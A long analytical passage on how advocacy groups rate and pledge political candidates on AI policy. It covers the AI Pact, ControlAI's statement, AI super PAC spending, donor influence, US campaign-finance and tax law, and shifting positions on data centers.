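*A pledge can commit a candidate to a fixed position on a subject that keeps changing.* A candidate who had promised in June 2026 to support "the bipartisan AI bill" would have been committed to a draft that its sponsors soon replaced. The usual solution is to tie the pledge to a policy instead of a bill, and to let it expire. That solves most of the problem, but developers could still change how they work in ways the definition doesn't cover, as the gap on internal use shows. Signers therefore need a way to withdraw publicly, with a date and a reason.

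*Asking for a signature can force a refusal that is hard to take back.* In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats seen as possible presidential candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders' call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) says that only one answered directly and that about half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, didn't respond. None backed a halt, but almost none criticized the idea either. Rahm Emanuel came closest, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

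Others raised related topics instead of answering the question. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff mentioned her bill on data centers and declined to comment on halting AI. The teams of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill on data centers' energy costs. Representative Ro Khanna said that AI should follow the principles of Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject.

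Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that these Democrats might be waiting for the midterm results before taking clearer positions. If Axios had been collecting signatures with a deadline, many of them would have had to refuse, and some would have repeated that refusal in later interviews to seem consistent. Because Axios was not, they could still change their positions. By early December Van Hollen had proposed mandatory independent evaluation of AI models, though not a pause.

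Sanders's wording made the question easier to dodge. Someone who thinks people can control today's models could agree with every word and want no change, while someone who thinks people can't control them would be agreeing to an immediate halt. A group can reduce the risk of public refusals by testing a pledge's text privately with a dozen campaigns and publishing it only once it has some signers.

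*A pledge may attract only candidates who risk nothing by signing.* Corporate PACs give mostly to incumbents, so the challengers who refused their money in 2018 gave up less than sitting members would have. Similarly, a Democrat whose primary has many voters worried about AI benefits from promising safety reviews. The headline about "key" races suggests that some of the AI Pact's signers faced close contests, but a promise can be popular in a close contest too. Readers could better judge what signers risked if the group listed each signer's race, the rival's position and any money the signer had accepted from people in the AI industry.

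Some pledges attract no signatories. In 2023 a writer named Fowler proposed one on the use of AI in campaigns, and GZERO Media reported that no candidate had taken it.

The most serious objection to the AI Pact is that a list of signers from one party can turn the issue into that party's cause. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, reports that when AI executives asked for government oversight in September, Vice President JD Vance said the request felt like a "Trojan horse", and that he worries heavy rules would protect large companies from small rivals. A Republican who shares that suspicion of large AI companies might favor independent testing, but a pledge funded by a progressive PAC and signed by Democrats gives that Republican a new reason to stay away.

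Democrats' AI bills in the next Congress will need Republican votes in the Senate, where most legislation takes 60 votes to advance. A group that wants a law would therefore do better to delay its launch until it has signers from both parties, even if the first list is shorter. The organizers could object that waiting would give Republicans a veto, and that Democrats will write most of the AI bills anyway. A group that mainly wants to influence Democratic primaries has less reason to wait, but it should then describe its pledge as a guide to those primaries.

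### ControlAI's statement

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has collected signatures for its *Campaign Statement* from across the British parties. The statement notes that prominent scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes specialized AI, which it describes as useful, from superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security". It says Britain can secure the benefits of AI and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The signers include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party.

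By May 5, 2026, the statement had 125 signers, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between its two houses, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did most of the work over 16 months, through more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterwards. That rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, so it would probably be lower for a random sample. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

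The last part of the statement was well chosen because signers ask the government to do only what Labour had already promised. A Labour MP could therefore sign without rebelling, and a Conservative could sign as a criticism of Labour's delay. Timing also helped, because ControlAI approached sitting politicians, mostly outside an election campaign. About half of the signers at Westminster are members of the House of Lords, who never face voters. An American group can copy the private meetings, but every member of Congress has to think about the next primary.

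The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment. That is fair as far as reputation goes, since few politicians had publicly linked AI to extinction when the campaign began. But the statement commits signers to little in their future conduct. It isn't a pledge, because signers say what Britain should do without promising anything about their own votes. A signer could vote against an AI bill and say it was the wrong kind of regulation.

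An amendment from March 2026 gives a rough idea of how many signers would go further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, including McDonnell and the Conservative Desmond Swayne. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed. More might have voted for the amendment, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May.

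### The Cancer Promise

ACS CAN shows how to ask for pledges in an election without backing any candidate. It invites all candidates for federal office to sign, publishes their responses, and neither endorses candidates nor gives them money. Its volunteers press those who haven't signed, but by a neutral rule. ACS CAN's *Tell Candidates* explains that their messages go to every Senate candidate polling at 5% or more who hasn't signed. By contrast, Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition".

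The 2024 list, in a version from before President Biden left the race, covers 62 candidates:

| Party | Listed | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31 | 20 | 65% |
| Republicans | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to sign the cancer pledge, although fighting cancer has support in both parties. Part of the gap may come from the pledge's text, which included access to health care, a subject on which the parties disagree. An AI group should expect some imbalance even if it treats both parties fairly. But a third of the listed Republicans signed, a far better result than the AI Pact's first list.

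ACS CAN handled missing answers well. It marked the other 32 candidates "This candidate has not yet responded" and drew no conclusion. One of them was Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much of the country's health legislation. Counting silence as opposition would have made him appear to oppose cancer research.

In five of the listed races, including the Senate contests in Maryland and Wisconsin, both the Democrat and the Republican signed the pledge, so it couldn't help voters choose between them. It could still be useful after the election, when volunteers can remind the winner of it.

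### Choosing what to ask for

A group that wants stronger AI rules could ask candidates to sign any of at least four pledges. The shares in this table are guesses about how many candidates for Congress would sign each one, and they illustrate how the choice of pledge affects what a voter learns. The last column gives the most information a voter could get from whether a candidate signed.

| Promise | Share who might sign | Maximum bits per candidate |
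|---|---|---|
| No preemption without federal standards | 85% | 0.61 |
| Mandatory testing, with no details | 75% | 0.81 |
| Government power to block a release | 30% | 0.88 |
| A pause on more capable AI | 3% | 0.19 |

*No preemption without federal standards* would probably attract the most signers, given the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the state-law moratorium. But a signature would reveal little about a candidate's views on frontier regulation, because candidates could sign to protect other state laws. The Office of Senator Markey listed some of the state measures that preemption could block, including protections for children, rules on deepfakes and efforts to slow rises in electricity prices, and caring about any one of these is a reason to sign. The pledge also needs to define "standards". Trahan could say that the audits in her draft with Jay Obernolte met the condition, while critics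 who thought the draft too weak could say that they didn't.

Markey's own request, made in late 2025, was easier to check because it specified a bill, a condition and a vote. He asked Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the annual defense bill if it contained the moratorium. Agreeing would have shown how much they cared, since it meant risking a vote against military funding.

*Mandatory testing* gets a high figure in the table only because the bits measure how evenly candidates divide, and the loose version would divide them partly by how they read "mandatory". Fewer candidates would sign the exact version, but its meaning would be clearer.

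*A power to block a release* is the best single choice for a group that wants to know who supports frontier regulation. A candidate can't satisfy it by backing a voluntary standard or a study. It also has some support on both left and right, at least in Britain, where McDonnell and Swayne both backed emergency shutdown powers. Like the draft questionnaire, the pledge would have to specify which side must go to court, because different candidates would sign each version.

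A pledge to support a pause would identify a few strongly committed candidates and reveal almost nothing about the rest. Potential 2028 candidates have been reluctant, which suggests that few would sign. Newsweek reported that Sanders has since urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which are at least things Congress could do. Outside Congress, strong demands can attract a surprisingly wide coalition. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, has the support of Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, according to Dawn, though none of these supporters has to defend a vote on it.

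ControlAI has tried a stronger demand in Germany, where its statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligent AI. ControlAI names one supporter on the page, the politician Matthias David Mieves. The German campaign is newer than the British one, so its shorter list of supporters doesn't prove that the stronger demand put people off. The English version of the statement says that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement, apparently a leftover from another campaign, so groups should proofread their pledges before asking politicians to sign them.

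A pledge on data centers can't replace any of these four. PBS reported that the moratorium bill from Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders was unlikely to advance in either chamber, so a candidate could promise to support it without expecting to vote on it. Many would do so because of concerns about electricity and water.

A group should let candidates sign each promise separately. An all-or-nothing pact has the same defect as an omnibus bill, because a candidate who accepts four of five promises looks the same as one who rejects them all. If 80% of candidates would accept each of five promises, and their views on each were unrelated, only about 33% would accept all five. In practice their views would be correlated and the figure would be higher, but the group would still lose signers and not learn which promise put them off. With separate signatures, a Republican could promise to support independent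 testing and leave the line on preemption blank, and voters would see both.

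## Ratings backed by endorsements, money and threats

Most groups that rate candidates or collect pledges leave it to voters to reward and punish candidates. In 2026, several groups with views on AI did some of this themselves, through endorsements, advertising and a written threat. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

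This spending is an imperfect rating of candidates. A group that spends a million dollars against a candidate presumably has a low opinion of them, but its spending also depends on which races are close, who is certain to win, and what its donors want.

### Leading the Future's criteria

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

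The group says it aims to elect people from both parties who support a federal AI policy, so that companies don't face different rules in every state, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the group, told CNBC that it wants a consistent national framework for regulation. He denied that it opposes state laws, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. All three Democrats it endorsed in May had said that AI needs regulating.

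Leading the Future's conduct suggests that it also wants light rules. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one New York adopted. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has spoken against state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, as Common Dreams reported. The group's support is therefore fairly good evidence that a candidate is open to preemption. It is weaker evidence of the candidate's views on frontier regulation, because a candidate can want a single national rulebook that requires strict testing.

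### Public First Action's choices

Leading the Future's main rival is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it may support candidates as a secondary activity. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. One of its three super PACs supports Democrats, one supports Republicans and one supports both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

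The group announced its candidate questionnaire in February 2026, and its network began advertising the same week, as Axios reported. The group therefore can't have chosen the first politicians it supported based on their answers. One ad promoted two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, which would write President Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. Other ads backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. The network later spent about $15 million supporting Bores.

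Blackburn got support mainly for child safety, Ricketts for export controls and Bores for frontier regulation. A voter who saw only a list of names would assume that all three wanted the same "AI safeguards". The list could be especially misleading in Nebraska, where Ricketts's November opponent, Dan Osborn, had signed the AI Pact. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, records $263,000 from the Public First network for Ricketts in his primary, months before the pact existed. That money doesn't show that the network preferred Ricketts to Osborn on AI. A group that endorses a candidate should state which policy the endorsement is for and which opponents it considered.

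Some of the network's choices did match a voting record. It spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost. Evans was one of the Republicans who voted in committee to keep the state-law moratorium.

### Threats from the Guardrails groups

A letter from Guardrails Action threatening candidates who did not commit to AI safety regulations came to light on October 7, less than four weeks before the election. A rater should be careful with any commitment made in response to such a letter. A candidate who had ignored the subject all year and committed in mid-October may only have wanted to avoid a fight. The promise still has some value, because voters can hold the candidate to it, but the rater should print its date and say what prompted it.

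A threat also works only if candidates can tell how to avoid it, and "safety regulations" could mean almost anything. Guardrails Action signed a letter, published by Check My Ads, against a federal preemption bill, which gives some indication of its views. A September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups lists specific minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. A candidate could accept or reject each of these, and reporters could later check whether the candidate had kept to that answer.

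The similarly named Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC backed by tech workers and labor unions, as Blavity reported when the group launched. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's plan to spend $1.2 million against three House candidates: Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, both Republicans, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Leading the Future had backed all three.

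That test differs from the one in Guardrails Action's letter. A candidate could commit to strong safety rules and still face attack ads because Leading the Future had endorsed them. If a group punishes candidates because of who supports them, a commitment no longer protects them, so they have less reason to make one.

Guardrails Alliance's case against Gomez was also thin. His entry in *The endorsed*, the alliance's mocking web page, which may be only a draft, mentions the endorsement and the risk to jobs in his district, but no vote, bill or statement of his.

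### Is industry backing fair evidence?

Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, built the website AI Money Watch to show whom Leading the Future supports and opposes. At launch, the site listed 21 races in which the network had spent money and 13 candidates it had endorsed. The figures come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, so anyone can check them. The site is a useful record of spending, but it tracks only one network. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, covers both sides and is a better source for readers interested in all AI money.

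Colin McGlynn, the group's AI policy adviser, argues that politicians who say they favor some regulation lose credibility if they take money from people who want none. This argument is hard to apply to Leading the Future, which says it wants federal regulation, though critics may doubt how much. Leading the Future is also a super PAC, so it can't give money to candidates. It buys its own ads, and candidates have no legal way to stop it.

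But candidates can publicly reject the support. In April, Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) asked Democrats in Congress to do so, naming Gomez and four others. The reply to such a request is better evidence than the endorsement, because it comes from the candidate. It's still weak evidence, because AI money was unpopular that year and a Democrat might disavow Leading the Future for that reason alone. In October, Greg Casar, the leader of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives were trying to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026).

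Super PACs also tend to back candidates who will win anyway. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. White explains that supporting near-certain winners buys goodwill cheaply and improves a group's win rate. In 2024, 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found the same caution in AI groups, which by late October 2026 had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

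Voters can infer more about a candidate's views from a super PAC's backing if the PAC chooses candidates for their views. Suppose half of 400 candidates oppose frontier regulation, and an industry super PAC backs 45 of the 400. If it chooses by views, it might back 40 opponents and 5 supporters, so 89% of its picks would be opponents. If it mostly chooses likely winners who aren't openly hostile, it might back 27 opponents and 18 supporters. Opponents would then be 60% of its picks, not much more than the 50% a voter would have guessed beforehand.

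The ads themselves rarely show voters what a candidate thinks about AI. For example, Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

Spending against a candidate is even weaker evidence about the rival who benefits. Leading the Future's ads attacking Bores helped Micah Lasher, but Lasher cosponsored the RAISE Act, so a rater would be wrong to count him as an industry ally because of those ads.

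Industry backing is a good reason to ask a candidate more questions. A rater can list the backing in a separate column with the amount, the date and the candidate's reply, but shouldn't score it, because an opponent could then turn a guess about the candidate's views into an attack. Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, in her primary. In the general election an ad attacked her for that support, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 opposing her, and she lost.

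### Jon Husted: a middling score and the most opposition money

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was the top target of AI-skeptic groups' spending, despite his middling 3.2 on Newsweek's skeptic-to-booster scale.

The two facts are compatible because a rating describes a politician, while a spending decision compares two candidates and asks how far money could affect the result. The expected benefit of spending is roughly:

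benefit = change in the chance of winning × difference between the candidates

The figures below are invented, except for Husted's score. In this example, a group has $1 million to spend and wants the winner to be as skeptical as possible.

| Race | Incumbent's score | Challenger's score | Change in the challenger's chance of winning | Expected change in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
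| Safe seat | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.004 |
| Close race | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1 percentage point | 0.012 |

The money does three times as much good in the close race, even though the incumbent there is much less of a booster and the candidates differ less. Husted was 2.6 points behind Sherrod Brown in a polling average shortly before the election. A group might also have wanted Democrats to control the Senate, which would make a vulnerable Republican a target whatever his score.

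Party mattered to at least some of the groups. Rouhandeh found that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. One of them, Tomorrow Together, is openly Democratic and put $2.5 million into ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Republicans in Congress favor data centers more than Democrats do, so some imbalance is to be expected. Finding out whether a group spends by party or by position would require comparing Republicans and Democrats who have similar scores and face equally close races.

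We also can't conclude that AI groups defeated Husted. Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* (2026) counts $127.5 million in outside spending against him by late October. AI-skeptic groups had spent nearly $10 million opposing candidates nationwide. Even if they had spent it all in Ohio, it would have been less than 8% of the total against Husted. Cryptocurrency companies spent more than $64 million to help him, for reasons unrelated to AI.

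A group that both rates candidates and spends on races should publish one list of ratings and another of spending decisions. For a senator like Husted, the group would list a "mixed record on data centers" in the ratings and cite the evidence. In the spending list, it would explain that it is spending against him because the race is close and it prefers his opponent. If it lowered his grade to justify the spending, nobody else could rely on the ratings.

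### Anthropic's money and Public First Action

Donors can capture a rating just as a party can. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, a quarter of the $80 million the group had raised by June. A second gift may have followed, since Sledge cites a late-July Reuters report of a $20 million donation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network.

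Critics object that a company shouldn't help to choose the people who will regulate it, even if it says it wants regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz among donors who have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. It argues that this money drowns out the public's views on AI. A ratings group that depends on Anthropic might also give its best grades to candidates who want the rules Anthropic wants, and lower grades to those who want stricter ones.

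Public First Action responds that Anthropic's gift can be used only to educate the public about AI policy, and that Anthropic isn't its only donor. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated. He also presents the group as a counterweight, meant to ensure that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". That argument has some force, because Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million, and a legislator who expects attack ads for writing a safety bill may be less willing to write one.

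The restriction on Anthropic's gift keeps the company's own money out of campaign ads, but the gift can still free other money for them. If a group had planned to spend $20 million of its own on education, a gift for that purpose lets it spend the $20 million on elections instead. Tax law strengthens this effect. A 501(c)(4) has to keep its election spending secondary to its other work, so the more it spends on education, the more it can spend on elections. Because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, outsiders can't tell who pays for its election work.

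None of this shows that Anthropic has influenced the group's choices. One can check by looking at policies on which Anthropic and most safety advocates disagree, such as how easily the government should be able to block a model. Anthropic's leaked bill would have made blocking harder than many advocates want. If Public First Action consistently preferred candidates who shared Anthropic's view on that question to equally electable candidates who wanted stricter rules, that would be evidence of capture. Carson's willingness to accept preemption in exchange for comprehensive federal rules is not enough to show capture, because plenty of people without Anthropic's money hold the same view.

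Leading the Future has the same problem on a larger scale. Curi reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation in the fall after pressure from tech workers. A group whose budget depends that much on one donor has good reason to keep that donor happy.

### Rules that would limit capture

A group that publishes ratings should name every large donor on the same page, with the amount and any restrictions on its use. It should also list the AI bills each corporate donor lobbies on, so readers can compare the donor's positions with the rubric. Some donors will refuse to give under these terms. The legal minimum isn't enough, because super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

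If the group publishes its criteria before it endorses anyone, outsiders can apply them and ask about any endorsement that doesn't fit. The criteria should include electability if the group considers it, so that readers can see when electability decided an endorsement.

A group that both rates candidates and spends money on elections could put a firewall between the two jobs. The people who assign grades shouldn't raise money or know where the group plans to advertise, and the people who buy ads should see the grades only when everyone else does. Even with a firewall, raters will still know about a donor as prominent as Anthropic. The firewall also gives little protection if one director oversees both sides and can dismiss raters for an inconvenient grade. The group could give raters fixed contracts that run past the election and have an outside panel regrade a sample of candidates.

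Refusing money from companies that the rules would regulate is the simplest protection and the most expensive. Public First Action would have given up at least a quarter of what it had raised by June. A group that only publishes ratings could afford to refuse, because it costs far less to run than one that buys television ads. Groups that want to rate candidates and also buy ads might leave the rating to a separate organization that takes no industry money.

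### What US law allows

The law treats these activities differently depending on who carries them out:

| Activity | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a neutral record of votes on many issues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grade members of Congress on AI alone | Only under narrow conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Endorse candidates or advertise against them | No | Yes, as a secondary activity | Yes |
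| Give money to federal candidates | No | No | No |
| Name its donors publicly | Generally not required | Generally not required | Required |

A charity that breaks the ban on campaigning can lose its tax exemption, and its donors can lose their tax deductions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explained how the ban applies to ratings in two rulings, Revenue Ruling 78-248 from 1978 and Revenue Ruling 80-282 from 1980. They judge five examples:

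| What the charity publishes | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Every member's votes on a wide range of subjects, without comment | Yes |
| All candidates' answers to unbiased questions on a wide range of subjects | Yes |
| Candidates' answers to questions that show a bias | No |
| Incumbents' votes on land conservation alone, distributed widely during a campaign | No |
| Every member's votes on the charity's own issues, marked for or against its position, in its regular newsletter | Yes |

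The conservation guide is the closest match to an AI voter guide. It contained only facts and endorsed nobody, but the IRS concluded from its focus on one issue that its purpose wasn't nonpartisan education. The 1980 newsletter marked votes as right or wrong but was still acceptable, because it covered all members of Congress, did not say who was running for reelection, did not compare anyone with a challenger, and warned readers against judging a member by a few votes. The charity also sent it to its usual few thousand readers after the session ended, without timing it for an election.

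These conditions rule out most of what makes a rating useful to voters, who want it before the election and with the challengers included. A group will also naturally distribute its rating where the race is close. A charity that works on AI could publish a table of votes for its regular readers after Congress adjourns in January, and leave the candidate guide to a separate 501(c)(4). It should have a lawyer read either one first, because the IRS looks at all the circumstances. In July 2025 the IRS told a federal court that the ban doesn't cover what a house of worship tells its own congregation about candidates during services, but that wouldn't help an AI charity.

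A 501(c)(4) can grade candidates, endorse them and pay for ads, as long as this isn't its main activity. The IRS has never set an exact percentage, and many lawyers advise staying well below half of total spending. Donations to such a group aren't tax-deductible.

The Supreme Court considered a rating of candidates in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). Before a 1978 primary, an anti-abortion nonprofit printed more than 100,000 copies of a newsletter that urged readers to vote "pro-life". It marked candidates "y" or "n" on three issues and carried photographs of 13 who had done well. A disclaimer said that the newsletter endorsed nobody. The Court held that the newsletter did in effect tell people to vote for particular candidates, and federal law then banned corporations from spending money on that. But the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the ban could not apply to this group, because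 it existed to promote political ideas, had no shareholders, and took no money from businesses or unions.

Public First Action probably could not have used that exception after accepting Anthropic's gift. It doesn't need the exception now, because in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Court let all corporations pay for independent election advertising. The earlier ruling about the disclaimer still matters, because a group that rates candidates and urges readers to vote for those with good ratings may have to report the scorecard's cost to the FEC as election spending, even if the scorecard says "this is not an endorsement" at the bottom.

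Spending must also be independent of the candidate. If a group consults a campaign about an ad, the cost can count as a contribution, which neither a super PAC nor an incorporated nonprofit may make to a federal candidate. The FEC has made some exceptions, such as allowing outside groups in 2024 to coordinate paid door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. Its rules also let a group ask candidates for their policy positions, but don't protect conversations about a campaign's plans or needs. A rater who calls a campaign to check an answer should therefore not discuss advertising or be the person who buys the ads. No one should privately offer a candidate support in return for a particular vote, since prosecutors could treat that as bribery.

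## Politicians who changed position on data centers

Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, candidates in both parties who had courted data-center developers began campaigning against them. A rater has to decide whether these politicians changed their views or only their public statements, and what to do with their earlier ratings.

### Four House Republicans and "local control"

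Four of the Republicans who voted in May 2025 for the budget bill containing the state-law moratorium later promised voters local control over data centers:

| Member | Race in 2026 | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley Hinson | Senate, Iowa | Decisions "should be made at the local level" |
| John James | Governor, Michigan | "Number one, local control" |
| Tom Tiffany | Governor, Wisconsin | "Give local communities the final say" |
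| Tom Barrett | House, Michigan | "I believe you should decide on data centers, not Washington" |

All four lost, but so did many other Republicans, so the results don't show what voters made of the contradiction.

Center for American Progress Action, which is aligned with the Democrats, made the charge of inconsistency, which depends on its reading that the moratorium covered data centers. The moratorium defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI, and the group argues that data centers fit this definition because they house such hardware. It also argues that the moratorium's exemption for laws that streamline zoning and permits for AI would make little sense if the moratorium covered only software. On this reading, a county could have sped up approval of a data center but could not have set special limits on its water use.

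There are two reasons to doubt that the moratorium would have blocked data-center rules. A building full of AI hardware isn't obviously an AI system. The clause also spared laws that treat AI like everything else, so a county could have kept a noise limit that applied to every large industrial site. The group itself mostly says the moratorium would "likely" have blocked data-center rules, and no court had to decide the question.

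A member could also support both local control of land and a single federal rule for AI models, as the White House's 2026 framework did. James's spokesperson instead told Dailey (2026), in *As James pushes local control on data centers*, that James had voted for the bill "to deliver historic tax relief", and did not directly address the moratorium. That could explain his vote on the whole bill, but not his committee vote against deleting the clause, which had nothing to do with taxes. The charge is strongest against James because he was the only one of the four who voted on the clause by itself.

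Barrett's office says he has "long opposed" government favors for data centers. Center for American Progress Action says Hinson discussed local decisions in an August interview without mentioning her vote. It quotes no explanation from Tiffany.

### Two governors

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a 20-year tax break for large data centers in 2015, and in November 2025 he called his state the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was recommending that legislators regulate the industry (Martinez, 2026, *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*). In September he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until other agencies had reviewed their effects.

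Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause the day after the election. He lost on November 3, and *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reported that his office cleared the agency to resume on November 13. The official reason was that the state's grid operator had finished gathering information. The operator had answers from 93% of the projects but did not plan to publish its findings until December 10.

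Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, included data centers in a fast-track permit program in 2024 and declared his administration "all in on AI" in June 2025. In July 2026, a Quinnipiac poll found that 56% of the state's voters approved of him but only 24% approved of his handling of data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026). In August, he removed data centers from the program and signed an order setting stricter standards. Shapiro was open about responding to public opinion, telling voters, "I hear you," according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. But Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) explains that his order is not a moratorium and that developers can still get around it.

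### Telling a change of mind from repositioning

Voters don't need to know what a politician privately thinks. They need to know whether the new position will last once the pressure eases. An act is good evidence of that if a politician who was only repositioning would be unwilling to do it:

odds of a real change after the act = odds before × (share of real converts who would do it ÷ share of repositioners who would do it)

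A rater might start with a 50% chance that a politician's change of position is real. If 95% of real converts and 90% of politicians who are only repositioning would give a speech about local control, the speech raises that chance to only 51%. If 40% of real converts but only 5% of repositioners would vote against their party, such a vote raises it from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a rater should give almost no weight to speeches.

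*Sponsoring a bill* is better evidence than a speech, but how much it shows depends on the bill's text and timing. Office of Rep. Tom Barrett's *Barrett Introduces Bills to Protect Local Communities from Data Center Overreach* (2026) describes two bills he introduced on August 20. One would stop federal agencies from overriding local zoning, and the other would ban members of Congress from signing secrecy agreements about data centers. The first wouldn't clearly prevent a repeat of 2025, because the moratorium was a clause in an act of Congress, not an agency's decision. The timing was also convenient, since the party's Senate campaign arm had reportedly just warned that hostility to data centers could cost it a crucial race in Ohio, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). Still, Barrett was departing somewhat from President Trump,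 who was praising data centers that same week.

Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, who also voted for the budget bill, took a bigger risk by proposing a bill that would cost developers money, which gave them a reason to oppose him. The bill would limit companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centers and deny federal tax incentives to developers who don't sign a binding agreement with the community, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

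*Voting against one's party* is usually stronger evidence. Barrett's office says that as a state representative he voted against data-center subsidies that his own party passed. The vote came years before the backlash, when he had little to gain from it. If the state's records confirm the vote, it is better evidence than both of his 2026 bills. Tiffany has a weaker record. His opponent's campaign said in a statement quoted by WNOV 860 (2026) that he had never introduced a bill in Congress to regulate data centers, which a rater should also check because the claim comes from a rival.

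Refusing industry money is a useful signal only if the industry offered some. A Better Wisconsin Together, a group critical of Tiffany, says he took thousands of dollars from lobbyists for data centers, OpenAI and Oracle. Returning a few thousand dollars would hardly have hurt a campaign for governor. Weigel (2026) observed in *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* that Republicans could criticize data centers without giving up tech donations. William Lawrence, the Democrat who beat Barrett, made refusing Silicon Valley's money part of his case for a federal data-center moratorium. A rater should ask candidates like him which donations they turned down.

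Abbott's pause shows that an act can impose a burden and still be a poor guide to what a politician will do later. The environmental agency suspended 17 construction approvals, which was a real burden on developers, but the governor could end the pause with a letter and did so after about eight weeks. A law would have been harder to undo, but in August he wouldn't commit to calling a special session to pass one (Towery, 2026, *Abbott Won't Commit to Special Session on Data Centers*). A rater should therefore consider how easily a politician can reverse an act as well as the burden it imposes.

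### Three rules for a changed position

Suppose a member called Ellis voted in committee in May 2025 to keep the state-law moratorium, which earned −3 points. In August 2026, three months before an election, Ellis sponsors a bill to protect state and local AI rules, which is worth +3. The group could handle this in three ways:

| Rule | Ellis's entry in November 2026 | Incentive for the next member |
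|---|---|---|
| Keep the old mark | −3 | Avoid a bad vote, but don't bother to change after one |
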